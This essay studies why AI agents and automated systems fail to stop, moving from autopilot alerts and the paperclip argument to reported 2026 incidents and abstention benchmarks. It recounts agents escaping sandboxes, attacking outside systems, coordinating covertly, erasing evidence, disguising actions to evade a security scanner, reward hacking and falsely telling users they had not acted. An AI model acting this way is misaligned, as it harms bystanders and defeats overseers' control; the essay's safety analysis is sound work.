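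An effort warning would have helped the Comair crew less, because the wheel moved little until the last few seconds. The autopilot disconnected because of the bank angle, and the NTSB recommended an alert as soon as the bank exceeds the maximum the autopilot would command. An alert at 30 degrees would have given the crew about eight seconds.

A fault in the autopilot can also cause a slow roll without much control effort. In December 1991, a Boeing 747 cargo aircraft on autopilot rolled so gradually that the pilots noticed only when it was in a steep bank. The bank passed 90 degrees and the aircraft lost about 10,000 feet before they recovered. A warning based on control effort might have missed this fault, but a bank alert would have caught it.

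The FAA adopted both kinds of alert in *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, a policy statement issued in February 2001. The FAA calls for an alert before an autopilot disconnects in a condition that would be hard to fly out of, such as when it has been close to its maximum roll authority for a specific period. If possible, the alert should give pilots time to put their hands on the controls. The FAA also notes that automatic disconnection may not be the safest response, although some faults inside the autopilot still require immediate disconnection.

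The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) calls this principle "bark before bite". It defines asymmetric icing as ice that forces the autopilot to sustain a command close to its maximum authority.

Retries can hide a fault in a computer service in the same way. Suppose each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of failing and a program makes up to three attempts. Then 99.9 percent of requests succeed. If the chance of each attempt failing doubles to 20 percent, 99.2 percent of requests still succeed, but the number of retries per 100 requests rises from 11 to 24. Counting retries would reveal the problem while the service still had spare capacity.

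Measuring a controller's effort as a share of its full authority works only if the figure for full authority is right. The Comair aircraft's stall warning had a similar weakness, and the aircraft was out of control before the warning came. The warning was set to activate at an angle of attack of about 10 degrees, well below the 18 degrees at which a clean wing would stall. But wind tunnel tests found that a wing with thin, rough ice and a small ridge could stall at 5 or 6 degrees.

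### The cost of false alarms

Industry commenters on the FAA's draft policy objected that some of the listed conditions occur in normal flight, so it would be hard to provide useful alerts without frequent nuisance alarms. Crews may start to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong, and an unnecessary alarm can distract them at a bad moment.

This concern had already affected the equipment on the Comair aircraft. The manufacturer originally designed the bank alert in its ground proximity warning system to sound at 40 degrees, but FAA staff thought this would cause too many nuisance warnings in training and required 50 degrees instead. Because the autopilot disconnected at 45 degrees, the alert came afterward, and on the accident flight it sounded about five seconds too late to warn of the disconnection.

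The manufacturer told the NTSB that it would be fairly simple to set the alert at 30 or 35 degrees when the autopilot was on and at 50 when it was off. This would largely avoid the problem, because pilots fly the steep training manoeuvres by hand. An autopilot that exceeds its own bank limit is already behaving abnormally.

An effort alert can also wait until the effort has stayed high for some time. Suppose a hidden fault develops on one flight in 100,000, but rough air briefly pushes the autopilot past 70 percent of its authority on one flight in 100. An immediate alert would give 1,000 false alarms for every real one. If the effort stays that high for ten seconds on only one in 10,000 flights without a fault, a ten-second delay cuts that to 10.

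On the China Airlines flight, an alert with that ten-second delay would still have sounded about half a minute before saturation. On the Comair flight, the delay would have used up most of the time between the autopilot's first resistance and its disconnection. Designers therefore need a shorter delay, or a different alert, for faults that develop within seconds.

Another commenter worried that alerts would make pilots depend more on automation and watch their instruments less. The FAA replied that the alerts were an added safeguard for crews, who still had to monitor the aircraft, and that pilots sometimes miss even obvious cues. A continuous effort gauge would avoid false alarms, but it would help only if somebody looked at it, and the China Airlines captain already had such a gauge in the control wheel.

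## Why a goal alone gives no reason to stop

Better information would have stopped both Knight's router and MCAS. But in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argues that a system with excellent information and a finite goal might still never stop. In his example, somebody tells a very capable AI to make exactly one million paperclips, which seems safer than asking for as many as possible. After the millionth paperclip, the AI still can't rule out a miscount or a false memory. If it values only success, counting again is better than halting. Building more sensors and computers to count with is better still, and this could eventually take resources that people need.

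The size of the goal makes no difference. *Superintelligence 12*, notes for an online reading group on the book, applies the same argument to an AI that has to make only ten.

### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. The AI always chooses the action with the highest expected value, which is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability and added up.
2. It values only success, so time, materials and side effects count for nothing.
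3. It is never completely certain that it has succeeded.
4. Some further action always raises the chance of success.

The premise about certainty is hard to deny, because an agent that learns from imperfect evidence can come very close to certainty but can't reach it in any finite number of checks. But computers round numbers. If the AI starts with a 2 percent chance of failure and each check halves it, standard 64-bit arithmetic will round the chance of success to exactly 1 after 49 checks. Continuing and halting then have the same value, so the goal still gives the AI no reason to prefer halting.

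Further action may not always help. A recount doesn't change the number of paperclips, so it is useful only because the AI can correct any mistake it finds. The AI might also lose a paperclip while recounting, and seizing a factory to make better sensors might provoke people to interfere. Once the remaining doubt about the count is smaller than the risk of the safest available check, the AI should leave the paperclips alone. It may still have reason to act, though, because if the goal requires the paperclips to keep existing, the AI has a reason to guard them against rust and theft.

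Designers can most easily change the premise that only success has value, by making the AI count the cost of its actions.

### What one more check is worth

Suppose the AI assigns a 98 percent probability to having succeeded, and each check halves the remaining chance of failure. The checks then raise the probability of success by 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and so on. Without a penalty for checking, every check is worth making. If success is worth 1 and each check carries a penalty of 0.0001, only the first seven are worth making, because the eighth would add only about 0.00008.

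| Check | Added chance of success | Chance of success afterwards | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.0049 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.9975 | 0.0024 |
| 5 | 0.000625 | 0.999375 | 0.000525 |
| 7 | 0.000156 | 0.999844 | 0.000056 |
| 8 | 0.000078 | 0.999922 | −0.000022 |

The AI makes seven checks and stops, leaving about a 1 in 6,400 chance of failure. An AI that saw no downside to checking would be just as certain of success after seven checks, but this one also weighs the downside of making an eighth.

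The penalty for each check doesn't have to be accurate. If the designers set it a thousand times too low, the AI stops after 17 checks instead of seven. If the gains shrink in some other pattern, they still can't add up to more than the original 2 percent, so at most 200 checks can each be worth 0.0001 or more. But the penalty has to apply to everything the AI might do. If the AI finds a way of checking that carries no penalty, it again has no reason to stop.

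### Harm that the cost term leaves out

An agent that ignores the harm it does to other people can stop much too late for them. Suppose each check also does 0.002 worth of harm to others, for example by using electricity they need. If the AI counted that harm, it would stop after three checks, but it ignores the harm and makes seven. The last four checks add about 0.0023 to the chance of success and do 0.008 worth of harm to other people. A program that retries a request to an overloaded server has the same flaw, since most of the burden falls on the server and its other users.

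Designers can add a missing harm to the objective only if they know about it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine an AI agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designers could forbid both tricks once they had seen them, but a great many others are possible.

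Marklund and colleagues also prove a minimum for how much information about the designers' preferences a safe objective must contain. In simplified form:

bits needed ≥ *D*/*a*

Here *a* is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the outcome that is easiest to achieve. *D* measures the gap between acceptable performance and that of an agent optimising an arbitrary objective. On a scale from 0 to 1, if acceptable performance is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective gives about 0.01, *D* is 2.3 bits. If *a* is one in a million, the designers need to supply at least 2.3 million bits. The requirement grows as *a* shrinks because most of the outcomes they approve of will be unattainable, so they need a long list of alternatives.

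Marklund and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could need millions or billions of terabytes of information. That seems too high, because they start from the terabytes it might take to describe one outcome completely, when the designers only have to pick out a safe one. If one outcome in a hundred were safe, that would take fewer than seven bits. The proof also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other, so an agent that learned one blackout was bad would know nothing about the next. A second version allows perfect learning within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Real systems generalise, so the theorem is a poor guide to how much information they need.

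A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposed telling the AI to make ten paperclips without disturbing the world, because a system that understood the first half of the instruction should understand the second. This argument is more persuasive now that language models can follow ordinary instructions. But the AI must also give enough weight to leaving the world undisturbed when that conflicts with making paperclips.

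### Accepting a good-enough chance

Designers could instead let the AI stop once success is likely enough. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option above a threshold, without looking for the best one. *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 post by Stuart Armstrong, gives the example of a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips. Once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten, its expected number is nine, so it doesn't need to count them again.

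Armstrong objects that a plan to maximise paperclips also passes the test. A maximiser can expect to make at least as many paperclips as an agent that sometimes settles for less. If the satisficer can rewrite its own code, turning itself into a maximiser may be the easiest way to reach nine paperclips.

In an example from the comments, a satisficer called Sally, again with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show. A coin toss decides whether she gets eight paperclips or a choice of prizes. If she wins the toss, the host first offers her nine, which she can turn down to get ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects an average of 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would hold out for ten and expect an average of nine. Sally can therefore meet her target only by becoming a maximiser.

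Other commenters replied that Sally could choose a complete strategy before the toss and stick to it. She would then turn down the nine without rewriting herself, though in this game she would behave just like a maximiser. Some also pointed out that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change, but it has no reason to avoid changing either, because the threshold doesn't determine which acceptable option it takes.

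Part of the disagreement is about where to put the limit. Suppose the designers give no value to any paperclip after the ninth. The AI then has no use for huge numbers of paperclips, but it still gains by becoming more certain that it has nine, so Bostrom's argument applies again. If the designers put the limit on the expected number instead, the AI can stop checking. But it may accept a gamble with a tiny chance of an astronomical number of paperclips, because the expected number is still high enough.

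The designers could tell the satisficer to choose the lowest-cost plan that meets its threshold. It would then usually make ten paperclips and stop, but this brings back the cost term, and the chosen plan could still cause harm that the term leaves out.

*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that try to make an expected value equal to a target, rather than at least as large as the target. If the target is nine paperclips, a plan expected to produce a million would not meet it. However, a plan with a 0.9 percent chance of producing 1,000 paperclips and a 99.1 percent chance of producing none also has an expected output of nine, so the rule needs further limits on how the agent reaches its target.

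A mathematical result also suggests that satisficing isn't enough by itself. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Alex Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, considers an agent that picks at random from the options above its threshold. If one set of outcomes is effectively several copies of a smaller set, then for most ways of reassigning values among the outcomes, the agent is at least as likely to choose from the larger set. Halting usually leaves fewer outcomes open than continuing, which is one reason some researchers expect capable agents to resist shutdown.

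The result counts possible assignments of values, but designers don't choose goals at random from those assignments. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the broader assumption that power is useful for a wide range of goals.

### Limits on time and resources

A deadline weakens Bostrom's argument considerably. If the AI must have a million paperclips at five o'clock today, nothing it does after five can change whether it succeeded. Telling it to finish "as soon as possible" doesn't have the same effect, because it could make the paperclips quickly and then spend years confirming that it had. Even with a deadline, the AI gains nothing by halting at five, so the designers still need to make halting the default. A deadline also doesn't limit how many resources the AI uses before five.

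A recurring goal, such as making a million paperclips every year, gives the AI a reason not to spend too long recounting one year's paperclips, because this could interfere with the next year's production or lead people to shut down the factory. But the goal also gives the AI a lasting reason to protect the factory.

Commenters on *Superintelligence 12* suggested limiting the energy the AI may use, the amount of computing it may do or the area in which it may act. These limits cover even ways of checking that nobody has thought of, as long as the checking uses the restricted resource. But it is hard to decide whose use counts. If the AI persuades a person to run a second factory, its own electricity meter won't show the extra power. If a limit is too tight, the AI may stop before making paperclips it could have made safely, which would be a false stop.

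### Choosing among ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different compromise called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by expected value, keeps a top portion of the distribution and picks from that portion at random. A 0.01-quantilizer keeps the top 1 percent.

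A 0.01-quantilizer picks any given action at most 100 times as often as the base distribution does, which limits how often it can do something strange. Its expected harm is therefore at most 100 times that of acting like the people it is modelled on, even if nobody has specified how to measure that harm. If one person in a million would build a giant counting machine, the quantilizer would build one at most once in 10,000 times, while a maximiser would build it every time if it scored best.

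The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* assumes that designers writing an objective may forget some possible failures, but not the mistakes they often make themselves. If people routinely waste hours on pointless recounts and the objective doesn't penalize the waste, a quantilizer may waste hours too.

MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they make the same kind of decision repeatedly. Deciding whether to continue is one such decision. Suppose that after each count, 99 percent of people would go home and 1 percent would count again. Counting again scores slightly higher, so it makes up the entire top 1 percent, and a 0.01-quantilizer that decides after each count will never go home. If it chose a whole plan at the start, the guarantee would apply to the plan, and the quantilizer would be at most 100 times as likely as a person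 to choose it. A person with a 1 percent chance of continuing each time would make ten recounts in a row once in 10²⁰ times, so the quantilizer would choose a plan that began this way at most once in 10¹⁸ times.

A quantilizer could also hand the work to a maximiser. MIRI argues that this would be unlikely if delegation were rare in the base distribution. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make the agents it builds, or improved versions of itself, quantilizers too. People often give tasks to optimising software, so delegation may not be rare enough for MIRI's argument to hold.

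Marklund and colleagues analyse a similar compromise, in which an agent's reward rises with its score but falls as it moves away from a set of harmless default policies. They prove that some combination of objective and optimisation strength will do better than the defaults, even when the objective contains little information about what people want. The proof doesn't show how to find the right strength. AI developers do something similar when they keep a language model close to its earlier version during further training, or end training early. Ending training early can limit what a model learns to exploit, but it doesn't give the finished model a rule for ending a task.

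### When to drop an intention

Researchers who studied intention wanted agents that would persist long enough to finish their tasks, and they also had to define when the agents should stop.

*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines a persistent goal as something an agent believes is not yet true, has chosen to make true later, and will not give up until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. Cohen and Levesque call an agent fanatical if these are its only grounds for giving up. A relativized commitment adds another condition, usually the reason for having the goal, and the agent can also give up if it no longer believes that condition holds. An agent buying milk for a guest can then stop if the guest cancels.

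*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) separates the rule for dropping an intention from the rest of the agent's design. Its blind, single-minded and open-minded agents differ only in that rule.

Suppose an agent is delivering a parcel. If the destination has burned down, a blindly committed agent keeps looking for it, while single-minded and open-minded agents give up. If the customer cancels the order, only the open-minded agent can turn back, because it can abandon the delivery once it is no longer one of its goals. The open-minded agent also gives up when the destination has burned down because Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that its goals are achievable.

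Cohen and Levesque's fanatical agent continues until it believes success is impossible, while a single-minded agent stops once it no longer believes success is possible. If two reports disagree about whether the building is still standing and the agent is unsure which is right, the fanatical agent keeps going and the single-minded one gives up. The single-minded rule is safer when the search does damage, but agents that follow it will more often give up on goals they could have reached.

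All these rules let an agent stop once it believes it has succeeded, but they avoid Bostrom's problem only if the agent can ignore sufficiently remote possibilities. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent believes something only if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible. If the paperclip AI always considers it possible that its memories are false, it never believes that it has succeeded. The logic doesn't specify how remote a possibility must be before the agent can ignore it.

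The logic also assumes that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed agent can give up an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so Rao and Georgeff can prove that it will eventually believe this. As they acknowledge, the proof doesn't require the agent to do useful work. It also shows that the belief will be true only for an agent whose beliefs are always correct. A real agent of this kind, stuck on an impossible task, could satisfy the assumption only by wrongly concluding that it had finished.

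None of the three rules includes harm as a condition for stopping. A single-minded agent will pursue an achievable goal whatever damage it does. An open-minded agent can stop because of the damage, but only if it is designed to drop the goal when the damage becomes too great.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

An agent could reconsider its goal after every step, but thinking takes time. In 1991 Kinny and Georgeff measured this trade-off in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by moving tiles into holes that appear and disappear as it works. A bold agent finished its current plan before considering another, while a cautious agent reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and compared each agent's score with the maximum available.

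The bold agents did better when planning took time and the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones kept stopping to reconsider plans that were still good. The cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly, because the bold ones wasted time on holes that had already disappeared and ignored new ones nearby.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a more complicated Tileworld. The agent had to refuel, could carry several tiles at once, and earned more for matching a tile's shape to the hole. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination.

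The most committed agent had a higher average score than the least committed agent at every rate of change. Its advantage was small in slowly changing worlds, where there was plenty of time to plan. The advantage grew as the world changed faster, then shrank as missed opportunities mattered more. At the slowest and fastest settings, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack therefore never found caution to be better. The studies defined commitment somewhat differently, which may explain the disagreement. Pollack's method, called filtering, ignores new options that conflict with the current plan unless they look important enough to trigger an override. An agent with a good override can stay committed to its plan and reconsider only when it detects one of a few events, such as the hole disappearing.

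Both studies provide good evidence that constant reconsideration can be wasteful. They provide much less evidence about runaways, because a Tileworld agent that persists too long only misses points. If every wasted trip had also damaged the grid, the best agents would probably have been more cautious.

### Systems that do not maximise

Bostrom's remaining premise, that the AI always chooses the action with the highest expected value, doesn't describe real systems well. Several commenters on *Superintelligence 12* objected that calculating the best action takes too much computation in a complicated world. People instead use rules of thumb, settle for a good result and move on. One commenter added that nobody would pay the electricity bill for an AI that never stopped optimising.

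Training doesn't reliably produce a maximiser either. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained model won't exactly pursue its training objective, and that this objective won't exactly capture what the developers wanted. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

These objections weaken Bostrom's prediction that an AI with a small, finite goal would take over more and more resources. Such a takeover would require an agent that is both very capable and willing to make enormous efforts for tiny gains. But the objections don't give a system a reason to stop. MCAS and Knight's router never calculated an expected value, and they kept going because their rules had no working condition for stopping. Training can also make a model persistent even if it never weighs the value of another attempt.

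The mismatch between training and behaviour also affects the proposed repairs, because a model that learns its objective imperfectly may learn the penalty term imperfectly too. Developers could penalise every unnecessary check during training and still get a model that checks too often in unfamiliar situations.

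## Why AI agents keep trying at impossible tasks

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, and many of them had tasks they couldn't complete in the intended way. They looked for other ways to pass instead of giving up.

A technical report by OpenAI describes the test, ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must use a known software flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, sealed-off environments with no intended access to the internet. To measure the agents' full ability, it switched off the safeguards that keep its public products from hacking. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but some found they could leave notes for each other on a shared service, and the notes grew into a message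 board. Agents also found a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they got into parts of Hugging Face's systems, looking for material about the test.

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' records for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. An unreleased research model ran about 95 percent of the agents involved, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

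### Hard tasks and long runs

Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

A task that no model has solved may be hard rather than impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to solve with the specified flaw. That would be at least 269 tasks, more than the 198 that no model has solved. Either the estimate is too high or models reached some correct answers by routes the creators didn't intend.

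Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to probe their sandboxes and join the message board. OpenAI varied this limit by giving agents different budgets of reasoning tokens, the units of text a model produces while it works through a problem.

Part of this increase may come simply from agents running for longer. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of trying something forbidden in any hour of work. Over 48 hours the risk is 38 percent, even if the agent never becomes more inclined to misbehave. In practice the hourly risk probably rose too. OpenAI found that agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on, and an agent that has used up the permitted approaches has only forbidden ones left to try.

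### Agents that already had the answer

Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without using the flaw. They could have submitted it and received full marks, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. But the instructions warned that other methods would fail, and the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym. They concluded that a second scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them.

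So the agents kept going. Some tried to stage a solution that would look legitimate, others tried to erase the evidence that they had seen the flag, and many tried to learn how the scorer worked. They could not learn this by submitting an answer, because submission ended the run. The agents had in effect reached the goal, but they were working towards a stricter success test than the real one.

Wijk and colleagues think this search for information about the scorer was the main reason for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on agents' search for the solutions themselves. The outside researchers had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts. It labeled the scorer as the primary motive for about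 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and the model that made them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself taken part in the attack.

An agent looking for an answer can stop when it finds one, but an agent trying to be sure it will pass an unknown check can always look for more information, much like the paperclip AI that keeps recounting its paperclips.

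One agent did stop, for roughly the reason that would stop a paperclip AI with a cost term. It was more than 90 percent confident in the flag it had calculated and was considering a further trick to fool the scorer. The only downside it considered was the risk to its own score. It guessed that the trick would help in fewer than 5 percent of cases and might ruin its run in more than 20 percent, so it dropped the idea and prepared to submit.

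### Recognising futility without stopping

Many agents recognised that their tasks were impossible. The agent that started the main message board had already concluded that its assigned flaw could never reveal the flag, because the program threw away whatever the flaw produced. The agent asked other agents for ideas in its first message.

Agents also often noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. One acknowledged this and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It had concluded that the task was hopeless, but took that as a reason to try something else. A working stopping rule would have ended the task at that point.

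More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, but they were not a typical sample. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6 percent ever used the board, and those that found it had usually been searching hard for a way around their tasks.

Refusals were rare. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and took no part. Another kept investigating Hugging Face but decided not to reboot or delete its machines. A third vetoed a plan to use email credentials found on a hacked system to ask a dataset's owner for access, because it regarded this as social engineering. The researchers found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none did. Some agents reasoned that reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone.

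Even agents that gave up on their own tasks did not always stop. Some believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag, so they turned to a new goal and volunteered for experiments that would probably end their runs but might help the other agents. One of them, which still had a very large budget, reasoned that the sacrifice was rational because its own prospects were already close to zero.

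OpenAI attributes this cooperation partly to training in which agents worked together through an official tool, a habit that carried over to unofficial channels.

Outside intervention ended most of the activity. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an external process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. At least one agent mistook the lockout for a service failure and decided to wait for the service to recover.

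### How training can reward persistence

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a completed task scores 1 and anything else scores 0. An agent that stops and correctly reports that a task is impossible scores 0, the same as one that submits nonsense. Continuing scores better on average as long as it has any chance of success. Like Bostrom's paperclip AI, the agent therefore has no reason to stop unless the developer deducts points for time or harm.

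Broken training tasks strengthen an agent's tendency to keep trying. In one common training method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose a task is missing a file that it needs. Out of 16 attempts, 14 end in wrong answers, one stops and reports the missing file, and one finds a forbidden workaround that the grader accepts. The workaround scores 1 and the rest score 0, so the average is 1/16. Training strongly reinforces the workaround because it scores 15/16 above average. The honest report scores 1/16 below average, the same as the wrong answers, so training makes it slightly less likely.

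OpenAI found real cases of this kind. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and set its update time to a particular value. The site offered no way to do this. The agent explored its environment, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time directly, and the grader rewarded it. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library by testing how a hidden copy behaved. Instead, it got access to the hidden copy, submitted it as its own work and earned a reward.

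Other training tasks were impossible by accident. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from files on the internet, but it couldn't reach them. It worked on the problem for a long time and tried to break through the restriction. Four days later another agent, which needed a missing database file, left the first known request for help on the shared service. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but its training runs are so large that it can't guarantee every task has a proper solution.

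OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that this kind of probing had become more common during one of the runs that produced the research model, and that cheating in general had also increased. Training that rewarded workarounds could explain both trends, but a model that is becoming more capable will also find more workarounds. This evidence comes only from OpenAI, because the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the causes in training.

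The grader's mistake is harder to avoid than it sounds because, as OpenAI notes, a good agent should often find hidden shortcuts. For example, a programmer who discovers that an existing function already does the job should use it. The grader has to distinguish that kind of shortcut from one that relies on the administrator rights, even though both finish the task.

### What the same persistence achieved

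On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described similar trouble with an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox. The newer model often kept trying. In one test, it had to improve the training of a small language model, and it found a new method that needed considerably fewer training steps. It had been told to post the result only on OpenAI's internal messaging system, but it followed the public benchmark's instructions, which were to post on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, a step where earlier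 models had given up, and then published the result.

The discovery was useful to other people. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but several participants had already seen it, and a series of record-breaking entries cited it. The persistence that led the model out of its sandbox is hard to separate from the persistence that made it a good researcher.

In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from recovering other systems' private solutions, and the model disguised what it was doing to get past it. OpenAI suspended access after incidents like these. It found that its models followed instructions less reliably as their runs got longer, and that training them to remember instructions helped. It then restored limited access with closer monitoring and reported no serious circumvention in the first few weeks.

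Long effort on a mathematical problem will not harm bystanders, however ingenious it is, because the permitted tools are little more than pencil, paper and logic. A failed proof only uses up computing time. An agent in a sandbox can respond to failure by acquiring new tools, which may belong to somebody else. A limit on the number of attempts would treat the two cases alike and might have ended the work on the conjecture too soon.

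### How quickly a reminder wears off

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studied four incidents in which its own agents attacked real systems during hacking tests. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic identifies two causes. One is recklessness, meaning a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. The other is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on.

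In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. During the run, it repeatedly described the internet as a simulation and clearly acknowledged signs of a real system in only about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system.

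Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. With added evidence that the target was real, the model said so in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead just as often, in about 45 percent. Like the OpenAI agents that knew their tasks were impossible, the model could reach the right conclusion without acting on it. A blunt statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22 percent of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

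In another experiment, researchers inserted a message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The reminder's effect depended heavily on how recent it was.

| Model's own turns since the reminder | Replays in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

After three turns of its own activity, the model was less than half as likely to stop as it was right after the reminder. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which the model continues a course of action mainly because it is already following it. The replays began from records that already contained bad behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to continue.

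Instructions can still have a large effect if they are present throughout. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its research models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products.

Anthropic's fourth incident shows why an agent also needs a way to stop once it decides to. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that now ends a task from outside when a model tries to escape its test environment.

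Training is a less certain cause in Anthropic's case than in OpenAI's. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but they did not become more frequent during training, and it could not identify a single root cause. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time.

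### Tests of whether agents stop

Incidents show that agents can fail to stop, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. Researchers have begun to measure the frequency by giving agents tasks that they should leave undone.

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated settings. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail. The agent should complete the first task but refuse or ask a question in the second, for example because a tool has failed, two records disagree or the instructions contradict each other. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and random choice can't beat 25 percent.

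They tested 17 models, running each task once per model. The best result was 59.5 percent.

| Model | Acted when it should | Stopped when it should | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was better at stopping than at acting. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same overall score but was better at acting. For both models, multiplying the first two columns gives roughly the third, so success on one half of a pair does little to predict success on the other. Newer versions of Claude and Gemini were better at stopping than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at stopping. More capable models are therefore not necessarily better at knowing when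 to quit.

The agents did best when they lacked a tool they needed (67 percent) and worst when they found conflicting evidence (28 percent). When the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74 percent of the failures came after the agent had seen that reason in a tool's output. In 115 runs, the agent took the critical action and then told the user it had not taken it. A typical mistake was to cancel a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

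In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) looked more narrowly at tasks made impossible by missing tools. They ran tasks from four public collections with three strong models and noted which tools every successful run had used. Removing those tools gave them 1,036 tasks that should have been impossible, and human reviewers agreed for about 95 percent of a sample. Nine models then had to judge whether a task was feasible and give a stop signal if it was not.

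GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5 percent of the impossible tasks, the lowest rate, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B had the highest, at 73.9 percent. Continuing until failure used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping early. Model size had no consistent effect. Larger Qwen models stopped more reliably, but the largest Llama model did worse than a smaller one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that each developer's training choices matter more than size.

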